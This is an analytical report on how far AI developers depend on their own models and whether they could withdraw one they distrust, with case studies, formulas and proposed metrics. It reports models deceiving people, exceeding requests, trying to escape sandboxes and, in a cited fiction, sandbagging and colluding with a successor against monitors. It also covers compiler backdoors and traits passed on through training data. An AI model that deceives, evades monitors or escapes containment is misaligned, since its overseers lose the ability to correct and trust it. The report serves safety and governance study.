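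Staff apparently began using Astra as a tool at about the time researchers were losing the ability to experiment on it. When OpenAI launched the model in early September, it said the model had been available inside the company for weeks. From August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, which suggests that it chose to supervise this use instead of stopping it. A developer can evidently distrust a model enough to restrict its use for one kind of work while expanding its use for another.

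The 2% is also a poor measure of lost research. OpenAI had already paid for the chips, so researchers had good reason to run something else on them, and they told the company that they had. But they had presumably considered the replacement experiments less important. If an hour of work on Astra was worth twice as much as an hour on another model, for example, the value of the week's work would have fallen by about 14%.

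Astra's starting point was also unusually low. Its computing power had already dropped after the July shutdown, and until August 6 most of its chips were running tests of the new safety and security measures. OpenAI's figures therefore describe the second of two cuts, and the first might have had a larger effect.

Losing one model seems to have been much easier for OpenAI to work around than losing a service that all the models shared. In July, OpenAI closed a service that many kinds of training relied on, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. In August, it restricted one class of model. Within a week, other models had taken up most of the computing power that Astra lost, and the total barely changed.

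OpenAI's decision to keep testing Astra during the restrictions suggests that a developer will rarely stop running a suspect model completely. The developer has to use the model to find out what is wrong with it and whether the safeguards work. When OpenAI began moving work to the more secure computers, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, but some of that research must still have been delayed.

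### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

OpenAI has not made clear whether its staff ever used GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work, or whether they stopped when it canceled the release. Ray reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said its concern for safety covered internal work on models as well as their release. That would be a good reason to stop internal use too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so. A company could decide that a model is too deceptive to release and still let its own researchers use it under close supervision.

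Even if staff did lose GPT-6.1 Astra, they still had other recent models to use. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Their main loss would probably have been a better ability to work without help, which was expected to be one of the new model's biggest improvements.

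The replacement came out on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports results that help show what OpenAI's staff would lose by returning to the earlier Astra. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a science test, at less than a third of the cost.

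For a company with a limited number of chips, the difference in cost could matter more than the difference in scores. If the price of these tests roughly reflects the computing power they use, staff who went back to GPT-6 Astra could do less than a third as much of this kind of work on the same chips. They would notice that reduction more than the slightly worse answers, particularly if they were used to running many agents at once.

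Newsroom America reports that many OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default instead of the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Sol came within half a point of on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol for everyday work and Astra for the hardest projects. If OpenAI had to withdraw only Astra, many employees might hardly notice, but those who did would probably be the ones working on the hardest problems.

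### Rivals' models and service outages

A developer that couldn't trust any of its own models might turn to a competitor's. The Decoder reported that some Google DeepMind employees may already use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's Gemini, which is some evidence that this would be practical. If they do, someone has presumably dealt with the security questions and got Claude Code working with at least some of DeepMind's code. Google could then expand that use much more quickly than it could start from nothing.

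It isn't clear how many employees do this or for what kind of work. A few researchers using Claude Code on side projects would be weak evidence that Google could move thousands of engineers to it, or that Anthropic would have the computing power to serve them.

Price could also be an obstacle. In the test of professional work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost about 20 times as much to run as GPT-6.2 Astra and scored 5.5 points lower. By that score, an OpenAI employee would lose about as much capability by switching to Claude as by going back to GPT-6 Astra. These are OpenAI's own comparisons, and they exclude nine tasks on which a different model had filled in for Claude. A developer in an emergency might pay that much for some of its agents' work, but probably not for all of it.

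A developer that uses a rival's model can also lose access to it through decisions it doesn't control. Any DeepMind employees who were using Fable 5 on June 12 would have lost it that evening, along with all of Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic could have turned to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Kahn notes was not under similar controls, but it had little reason to because it still had its own older models.

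A service outage could be a better test than any of these cases, since it comes without warning and can take away all of a developer's models at once. No documented case has turned up in which a developer described what its own staff did during one. Such an account would need careful reading, because most outages end within hours, and staff can spend that time in meetings or wait. Employees might also keep working through an outage that customers notice, if the company runs separate copies of its models for internal use.

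### Why the older models were enough

No developer appears to have struggled to stop using a model in these cases. Anthropic needed less than seven hours, and OpenAI shifted about half of Astra's computing power to other models within a week. But the cases have much in common that made stopping easier.

One reason is that the withdrawn models were new. OpenAI released one Astra model in early September, planned another for October and released a third in mid-November. At that pace, employees who lose the newest model can return to one they were using a few weeks earlier, with tools and habits that still suit it. They have little time to become dependent on any single model, although they have had much longer to become dependent on the family it belongs to.

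Anthropic's suspension and OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning were also short, and people can put off a lot of work for two or three weeks if they expect to get a model back. An engineer at Anthropic who had a difficult job for Mythos 5 on June 12 could have waited until July to do it. If the company had said Mythos 5 was gone for good, the engineer would have had to do the job some other way, and the effects of losing the model would have been easier to see.

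An older model isn't necessarily safer. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had withdrawn Astra in September and gone back to Sol, it might have doubled the number of such incidents. Going back could still be the right choice if Astra's remaining faults were worse or harder to detect, but a developer would have to compare the two models first.

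The public cases may also be the ones that went well. Anthropic could hardly have hidden the loss of a product its customers used, but OpenAI chose to describe its pause of the long-running model and presented it as a success for its gradual approach to releasing models. A company that tried to withdraw a model and gave up because too much work had stopped would have little reason to tell anyone.

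None of the cases found so far involved a developer losing a whole model family. The nearest example involves a customer, the US government. Kahn reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the terms of a military contract, and that in early March the Pentagon told the armed forces to stop as well. These agencies had to give up every version of Claude, but they could buy models from other companies and were not using Claude to write the code for its successor.

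## What stopping would cost and what would make it hard

If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, it is tempting to conclude that Anthropic would lose 80% of its output without Claude. But engineers there also merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. Together, the two figures give the amount of code that isn't credited to Claude, compared with all the code merged in 2024:

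8 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.6

By this arithmetic, removing Claude's lines would still leave each engineer merging 1.6 times as much as in 2024 if Claude's share were 80%, but only 0.8 times as much if it were 90%. The remainder would equal the 2024 level at a share of 87.5%, and Anthropic has published figures above and below that.

These results are only illustrative. The 90% figure includes scripts and experimental code, which the eightfold figure leaves out, so the second result combines figures that cover different code. The remainder also includes lines that ordinary software generated. If those lines make up a third of it, people are writing about 1.1 times as much as in 2024, rather than 1.6 times.

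Neither result predicts what would happen if Claude disappeared, because engineers now spend much of their time directing and reviewing its work and would write more code themselves without it. If they went back to exactly their 2024 output, the amount of merged code would fall by seven eighths, whatever Claude's share had been. Research progress would fall by much less, perhaps by about half, since AI seems to have roughly doubled Anthropic's pace at most.

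### A rough formula for the delay

No developer appears to have published an estimate of how far a withdrawal would set it back. The formula below comes from no published source and is only meant to show which quantities matter:

progress lost = T(1 − S′/S) + R

T is the length of the withdrawal. S is the company's speed with the model and S′ is its speed with the fallback, where 1 is the speed of working without AI. R is the time the company spends rechecking what the model has already done. The answer is in weeks of progress at the company's earlier speed. For a withdrawal of four weeks, it gives:

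| Speed with the model (S) | Fallback | Speed with the fallback (S′) | Rechecking (R) | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No AI | 1 | None | 2 weeks |
| 4 | No AI | 1 | None | 3 weeks |
| 2 | An older model | 1.7 | None | 0.6 weeks |
| 2 | An older model | 1.7 | 2 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

A speed of 2 is close to the estimates for Anthropic as a whole. Its researchers reported a speed of 4 for their own output, which is probably too high for the company. The 1.7 is invented, because nobody has published a measurement of how much slower a developer is with its previous model. If it is about right, a developer would lose three working days in a month with the older model.

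Rechecking could easily take more time than that. If a quarter of the staff spent eight weeks reviewing the withdrawn model's work, the company would lose the equivalent of two weeks of work by its entire staff. Skipping the check would save that time but leave in place any damage the model had done.

The formula treats both speeds as fixed, which is reasonable for a month but not for a year. People would get better at working with the fallback. A company that kept its models would probably speed up. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that went a year without AI would lose six months of progress if its speed would otherwise have stayed at 2, but just over seven months if it would have averaged 2.5.

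### Why people might not get their old speed back

Setting S′ to 1 assumes that people without AI would work as well as they did before they had it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they might not. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who only watches gets little practice, and machines tend to fail in unusual situations, which take more skill than normal ones. She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

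AI developers still employ many people who learned to program before coding agents existed, but one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is close to the situation Bainbridge described, because the employee would have to take over just when the work was hardest to understand.

The comparison with industrial plants is limited because a plant operator may have only minutes to prevent an accident, while engineers can spend a week reading code. Bainbridge's argument applies better to people who supervise training runs or thousands of agents, because a fault in those systems can spread before anyone understands it.

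A general loss of skill would also matter less than one might expect. If people without AI worked at only 80% of their old speed, a company that had been twice as fast with AI would lose 2.4 weeks of work in a month without it, instead of 2. The larger danger is that nobody would be left who could do a few essential jobs. If no one could restart a failed training run, everyone waiting for its results would be stuck, however well they could program.

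Over three months, Anthropic's engineers merged code at eight times the 2024 rate per person. Many of the staff think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it, so the code from 2025 may be the hardest to take over. The company also observes that fixing other people's bugs is slow because it is hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. If Claude were gone, most recent code would be unfamiliar to the engineers. They wouldn't need to understand all of it, though, because they could leave working code alone and delete what nobody needed.

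For some tasks, people might not reach the same result even with more time. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training. Still, a company that gave up AI would probably miss some later improvements altogether, although it would keep the ones it already had.

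Colleagues might be less able to help than before, because they too would be relearning the work, and the office hours and help channels people once used have been fading. There might also be too few colleagues. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. A company that grew this way would never have employed the other 900, so it could not go back to an earlier arrangement. It would have to hire and train people while already behind.

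### Code that a distrusted model has written

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic attributes the risk of heavy use partly to the amount of critical code a model might write, which gives it chances to insert vulnerabilities. Removing the model would not remove any vulnerabilities it had already inserted.

Reading the code may not be enough to find them. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, which turns the code people write into a form a computer can run.

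1. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it would also accept a password he had chosen.
2. He altered it again so that, whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler, it would add both alterations to that version.
3. He then removed the alterations from the compiler's source code and compiled this clean code with the altered compiler.

Anyone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong, yet the new compiler would still add the backdoor. An AI developer therefore has to review both its code and the tools that build, test and check that code, because a distrusted model may have worked on all of them.

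Thompson's trick is harder to carry out than it sounds, because the altered compiler has to recognize programs even after other people have rewritten them. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler also showed a way to check for it, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the final program with the suspect compiler. If the compilers behave predictably, any difference could reveal tampering.

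Building a clean copy and looking for differences can help protect ordinary software, but not AI models. Two training runs with the same data rarely produce exactly the same model, so differences between a successor and a clean copy wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the successor.

### Training data and successors

According to Axios, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for generating data and for coding. If a later model learns from data that a distrusted model produced, it might pick up some of the same faults. Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing anything harmful from the data first might not be enough to prevent this.

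Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a second model, the student, on them. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile. LoRA trains a model further by keeping the original model fixed and changing only a small addition to it. The effect appeared when the addition was moderate in size, and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it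 mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none.

These results are fairly reassuring about successors, because a developer building a new frontier model would normally train all of it. The original effect also needed the teacher and student to start from the same base model, and a successor may start from a new one. However, Nief and colleagues tested only small models whose weights are public. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not examine how it works there because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains those models for customers.

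Other experiments suggest that traits can spread more robustly. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which a teacher model passed an attitude to students from other model families through ordinary training data, even after the researchers had paraphrased all of it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread most when the data came from the misaligned teacher's own model family, but still spread substantially when the data came from another family.

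*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is closer to what a developer would face, because its student models learned from records of agents at work. A filter removed between 39% and 84% of what the unsafe teacher models produced, yet students trained on the rest still became less safe. The remaining actions were milder than an ordinary model's, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious.

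The unsafe teachers' plans were about 9 to 14 words long, while the ordinary model's were about 65, and a simple program that looked only at which words the plans used could tell the two apart every time. A developer that compared its data this way might notice something odd, but it would not learn what the student was going to pick up.

In all these experiments, researchers planted the trait on purpose and trained the student on data made for the test. A real successor learns from a mixture of sources, and nobody has shown how much of a distrusted model's behavior would carry over to it. Filtering is therefore useful but can't establish that a successor hasn't inherited that behavior. Retraining the successor without the distrusted model's data is more reliable, but it requires good records of where the data came from and could make R much larger.

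### Monitors built on the same model

A developer that distrusts a model may also have to distrust the systems that check its work. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update lists AI-assisted review of code changes among the measures that can block harmful actions. OpenAI's newer system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, then passes anything worrying to automated investigators. If those reviewers or investigators run on the distrusted model, the company must replace them at the same time as the model.

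A monitor from another company would be less likely to contain the same deliberate backdoor, but it might make many of the same ordinary mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much more often models make the same mistakes than chance would predict. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The study predates today's models, and two models can miss the same bug without sharing a hidden aim. Still, the similarity in mistakes is a reason to have people check a sample of the work, even if the monitor comes from a competitor.

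### When an older model is a safe fallback

An older model may or may not be a safe replacement, depending on where the fault came from. Suppose a company finishes model A in January, starts using model B in March, and begins training model C in April on data that B generated. If the company comes to distrust B, it can go back to A, which it finished before B could influence it, but it can't simply move on to C, because B's data may have affected C. If the company instead suspects data it used to train both A and B, A is no safer than B.

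The company also has to know that its copy of A is the one it tested. It can check this if it recorded a digital fingerprint of the file in January, before B had access to its systems, and kept the record where B couldn't change it. But B may since have written changes to the tools staff use to access A, so going back to A without checking those tools could leave some of B's work in place.

Older fallback models are less useful. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made training code about three times faster on Anthropic's test, a slightly smaller speedup than a skilled person could achieve. A company that had to go back a year would have a model no better at this task than its own engineers. It would probably lose far less if it had to go back only three months.

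An older model can have faults and still be the better choice. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a company falls back from a model called Agent-4 to the earlier Agent-3. Agent-3 is also misaligned, in that it flatters people and hides its mistakes, but it isn't working against the company. A developer can manage those faults by checking the model's work more, which would be much less reliable against a model that was trying to avoid being caught.

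### Why a developer might keep using a model it distrusts

Even if a developer could manage without a model, someone would still have to decide to stop using it. In a 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, doubted that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade developers to stop using it. AI 2027 describes in detail how a company might end up still using its AI.

In the scenario, the company OpenBrain relies on its model Agent-4 for most of its research and for its computer security. Staff discover that Agent-4 does some alignment tasks better when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Detectors also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work doesn't call for it. But the detectors sometimes raise false alarms, and each sign could have an innocent explanation.

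The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3. It argues that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to it. The company still uses older models as monitors, but they are too weak to keep up, and Agent-4, which is supposed to monitor its successor, colludes with it.

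In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down but keeps Agent-4 running at first. Staff stop its copies from communicating freely, then question several of them separately about their research. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut the model down. At a real company, a partial restriction might also cause little disruption and produce the evidence the company needs before it will accept a full withdrawal.

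The scenario is fiction and its vote goes both ways, so it is no evidence of how a real company would vote. The conditions it sets are more useful, because one can ask how much they matter. If a competitor moves as fast as the developer did before the withdrawal, and the developer has nothing to recheck, the formula gives the time until the competitor catches up as the developer's lead divided by (1 − S′/S).

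| Fallback | S | S′ | Time until a two-month lead is gone | Time until a one-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older model, with invented speeds | 2 | 1.7 | 13 months | 7 months |
| No AI, at about Anthropic's estimated speed | 2 | 1 | 4 months | 2 months |
| The safer model in AI 2027 | 70 | 20 | 2.8 months | 1.4 months |

The last row uses the speeds of Agent-4 and Safer-1, the more transparent model that OpenBrain builds after shutting Agent-4 down. OpenBrain's dilemma is severe because the replacement is less than a third as fast. A developer whose older model was nearly as good could keep a two-month lead for about a year, which is long enough to investigate most suspicions. The one-month column reflects a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two American competitors are each a month behind. That scenario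 also revisits the assumption that a company would shut down its best model after learning it was misaligned.

Competition can delay a decision to stop even when everyone can see the danger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes an economic model of two companies whose research could cause a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. If each can monitor the other well enough, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A company's internal use of an AI model is especially hard for a competitor to observe, so the competitor might never get this confirmation. The result applies less well if a company fears sabotage of its own systems, because it would then gain from stopping whatever its competitor did.

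A developer might also argue that it needs the suspect model for protection. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the need to build defenses as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If models do most of a company's security work, as OpenAI expects, its managers could make a similar argument against withdrawing one. This argument would be weak if the suspect model were guarding the systems, but it could still delay the decision.

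A company could also lose customers by withdrawing a model. It could stop using the model internally and keep selling it, but buyers would reasonably ask why they should trust it when its own developer no longer did. The company would have to explain its decision or keep it secret, and either prospect would give it a reason to wait for better evidence before acting.

### What developers have done so far

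Developers have already stopped using models despite the competition. In a case close to the one Shlegeris asked about, OpenAI paused a long-running model. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the model had learned to persist so well that it tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

This shows that an attempted escape can be enough to pause a model's use, but staff got the same model back after further training. If a model had been hiding a more serious aim, a company might still have attributed the attempt to persistence and retrained it in the same way.

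Anthropic withheld a model after its most capable system escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher, according to The Next Web. Withholding a model is a real sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models, but it doesn't require employees to stop using the model. The same is true of OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so neither case shows that a developer could stop using its own model.

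In each known internal withdrawal, the developer was responding to a specific incident, a test result or a government order. These cases don't show what a developer would do with the kind of evidence OpenBrain had. Such evidence may become more common. Pachocki warns that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, because advanced models can manipulate it or do complex tasks without it.

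### Promises to slow or stop

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop the development or deployment of systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeats the promise in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and adds that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider "internal deployment". That term suggests that OpenAI counts its employees' use of a model as deployment, so the promise probably covers taking a model away from employees.

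OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, gives the promise some formal backing. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the company's "critical" threshold, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. The leaders who decide whether a risk is acceptable are therefore also responsible for keeping up with competitors.

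OpenAI paused training and restricted Astra in the summer of 2026, which is a better reason to believe the promise than its wording is. But both times the concern was mainly cyberattacks, where a company can test what a model is able to do. A threshold for suspected disloyalty would be much harder to define.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. Because this depends on a wider agreement, it offers little guidance on what Anthropic would do if it alone had reason to distrust its model.

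Companies can also change the thresholds that would make them act. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds in 2026. One used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model could now give considerable help without crossing that threshold, though there may be good reasons for the change, since a vague threshold is hard to apply.

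Both companies have called for rules that don't depend on one developer's judgment. Lehane wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and Pachocki thinks the companies' voluntary frameworks should become mandatory, with outside enforcement. Such rules would make stopping easier for a company that fears losing its lead, because its competitors would have to stop under the same conditions.

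### Does it help if only one company stops?

Anthropic believes one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause. It would change which company led without creating the wider public discussion that Anthropic thinks is missing. This is a reasonable objection to pausing alone to give society more time.

The objection that competitors won't stop is much weaker against withdrawing a distrusted model. If a model is adding backdoors to its developer's code, taking it off that work immediately prevents new ones, whether or not anyone else stops. The objection has more force if competitors' models have the same faults, because the most careful company might then lose its lead to one that hadn't looked for them. Even so, it would be strange for a company to keep using a model that sabotages its code because a competitor's model might do the same.

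Anthropic's statement is also only about pausing development. A claim that the company could immediately do without Claude would be much more surprising.

### Which premises matter most

The argument that a developer would keep using its model assumes that the evidence stays ambiguous, competitors are close, and the fallback is much slower. If any one of these assumptions is wrong, stopping becomes considerably easier. A company with conclusive evidence would have trouble defending inaction to its own staff, and one with a good fallback could stop on weaker evidence.

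The opposing case relies heavily on developers having another model to fall back on. That assumption looks sound today for a single new model, since developers have usually had another only a few months older. A developer would therefore very likely pause one model after a clear incident. If it had only hints of a problem, it would probably try closer monitoring and tighter permissions first, which could be the right choice if those measures were likely to reveal more.

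The premise mostly fails if the company has to stop using a whole model family. The company would have to rely on a competitor or its own staff, and recheck years of work instead of months. It would also be most likely to face this choice when its evidence was weakest, because a fault that went unnoticed through several generations of models would presumably be subtle. Under those conditions, the AI 2027 committee's vote to continue seems more plausible than its vote to stop.

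## What could be measured instead of the share of code

Measuring dependence requires estimating how much output a company would lose without the model, how long it would take to switch, how good the fallback is, and whether anyone could recheck the model's past work. These can vary separately, so one number is unlikely to cover them all.

### GovAI's 14 metrics

The most detailed published list of alternatives is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI. The paper proposes 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. The metrics weren't designed to measure dependence, so the last column of this table goes beyond the paper.

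| Group | Metric | What it could add about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on AI research tasks | Little; it measures ability |
| Experimental | Scores of people alone, AI alone and both together | Output lost without AI |
| Experimental | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Quality of a fallback monitor, if the company tests one |
| Experimental | Tests for misalignment | Reasons to withdraw a model |
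| Experimental | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Little; it measures progress |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Staff's guess at the output lost |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Use only |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Which work people still practice |
| Operational | Defects in AI's output, by level of review | Ability to recheck past work |
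| Operational | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Reasons to withdraw a model |
| Organizational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | People available as a fallback |
| Organizational | How the company divides its computing power | Use only |
| Organizational | Computing's share of research spending | Use only |
| Organizational | What AI may do without approval | Tasks that someone would have to take over |

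Three of the metrics measure only use. For example, a company could double the computing power its agents consume and be no less able to work without them.

The experiment that compares people alone, AI alone and both together comes closest to a test of withdrawal. The gap between people alone and people with AI estimates what a company would lose without any model. Chan and colleagues warn that the result depends on the tasks chosen and the participants' expertise, which also makes it hard to compare one year with the next. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit programmers, as METR did, but a developer could run the experiment with its own staff during working hours. If it added a group that worked with the previous model, it could also estimate what it would lose by going back to that model, the kind of withdrawal it is most likely to need.

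Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that sorts what is on their screens into activities, such as writing code, monitoring experiments, prompting an AI or reviewing what it produced. The most useful figure for judging dependence would be the hours people still spend on a task without AI. If nobody at a company has restarted a failed training run by hand for six months, the company can't assume that its staff still know how to do it.

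Suppose a team of 20 works 800 hours a week and spends 40 of them debugging without AI. The mean is two hours per person whether everyone does two hours or one person does all 40, but in the second case the median is zero. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers, which would help reveal that the team has only one practiced debugger, who might be away when the team loses access to the model.

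Time records can't measure how hard people are thinking, and staff may reasonably object to software that watches their screens. A change in the company's priorities can also change the hours.

The defect metric measures rechecking more directly. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and training logs, and record who reviewed each one, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up and how long they took to appear. If reviewers without AI missed many more defects than reviewers with it, the company would have trouble auditing a distrusted model's work by hand.

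That comparison could easily mislead, because companies presumably review risky changes more carefully. If reviewers studied 100 risky changes closely and missed defects in 10, then glanced at 900 routine changes and missed defects in 18, the defect rate would be 10% after careful review and 2% after a glance, even though careful review hadn't made anything worse. A company could avoid this problem by choosing the level of review at random, at least among routine changes. It would still count only the defects that somebody eventually found, so a low rate could mean either that the code is good or that nobody is finding its defects.

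A list of what AI may do without human approval would be much easier to produce, since a company that uses agents has to decide this anyway. Chan and colleagues give examples such as changing production code, starting training runs and opening sensitive data. Adding a column that names who or what would take over each action would turn the list into a rough withdrawal plan. Written permissions can differ from practice, however. If a person must approve each training run but approves every request within seconds, the company may depend on the model's judgment more than the list suggests.

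Most of the 14 metrics detect automation only after it has happened. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, but a company about to sell shares has an incentive to overstate it, so it isn't clear whether to adjust the numbers up or down.

### CSET's seven signs

Toner and colleagues list seven signs of automation that one could look for inside AI companies:

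- how the company divides its research spending
- whom it hires and lays off
- how large and sophisticated the tasks it gives to AI are
- which tasks AI research involves
- how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones
- how fast its research is progressing
- what its researchers say about all this

They consider the researchers' impressions and the measurements of progress both especially valuable and feasible to collect now.

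These signs mostly measure use or speed, but two are more informative about what a developer could use in place of its own model. A company that lays off its entry-level research engineers loses some of the people who could take over from a model. If every developer keeps its best model to itself for a long time, a rival's public model becomes a worse substitute. The size of the tasks AI does is harder to interpret, because a company may give an agent a month-long project that the company doesn't need.

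### What drills have found elsewhere

Other organizations find out whether they can manage without a system by turning it off. Google began a program of deliberate failures, called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of the program in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that the organizers also keep key experts and leaders from taking part, to see whether everyone else can cope. Losing a model that wrote most of a system would create a problem similar to losing those experts.

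The first major outage that Google staged was of its source code servers, and it revealed several critical functions that relied on those servers and had no backup. Haney (2015), in *Failure Is Not an Option*, recalls that the test began at 6 p.m., and that thousands of engineers with nothing else to do went to the company's cafes when dinner started half an hour later. *Weathering the Unexpected* places the rush for dinner in a later drill, but either way a great many engineers could not work.

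In that later drill, Google simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data center near its headquarters. Some teams planned to move their services to their own workstations. But the organizers had also disconnected the headquarters, and the outage broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations anyway. An AI developer's fallback could fail the same way if, say, the tool that moves agents to an older model relied on an agent running the new one.

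Google's written plans did not help much until people had practiced them. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the organizers learned that the conference line could hold only 40 people.

Each exercise took hundreds of staff several days, and some caused accidental outages or lost revenue. Google therefore lets teams exempt a service they already know would fail, and counts it as a failure. At an AI company, the list of exemptions might be the most useful result, because it would show which work the company knows it can't do without the model.

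Google has also used planned outages to prevent dependence on Chubby, an internal service that other programs use to coordinate their work. Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends occasionally taking a system offline if it has been more reliable than promised, because people will otherwise come to rely on it. Planned outages of the newest model could likewise stop an AI company's tools from becoming unable to run without it before anyone notices. Short outages would probably do less to keep people's skills from fading.

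Hospitals are a useful comparison because they have to keep treating patients when their computers fail. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a rehearsal of a complete 72-hour computer failure, compressed into three hours, at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, in May 2022. Staff had spent the previous eight months finding out what relied on computers and preparing paper substitutes. The share of units with a written plan for such a failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%.

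Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that the preparation had helped more than the drill, but they still expected departments to manage only a quarter to a third of their normal work on average. The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, did best. An AI company might likewise find that its least modern team would cope best with losing a model, but that wouldn't justify keeping every team that way.

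A drill can also directly measure how well a fallback works. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned shutdown of about 90 minutes during which staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system. Each took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. But the hospital had warned its departments and scheduled the shutdown for 2 a.m., so the result is weak evidence of how the fallback would perform in an unexpected failure at noon.

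A breakdown of electronic health records shows why output alone can mislead. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that workload rose substantially, while the effect on crowding varied. In some places, patients may have waited no longer because staff worked harder, which people can't keep up forever. Taking records away from randomly chosen emergency departments for a controlled experiment would have been neither practical nor ethical, but an AI developer can fairly safely take its models away from randomly chosen engineers.

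### Four direct tests

The following four tests for AI developers are this report's own suggestions, using ideas from METR's trials and from the drills at Google and in hospitals.

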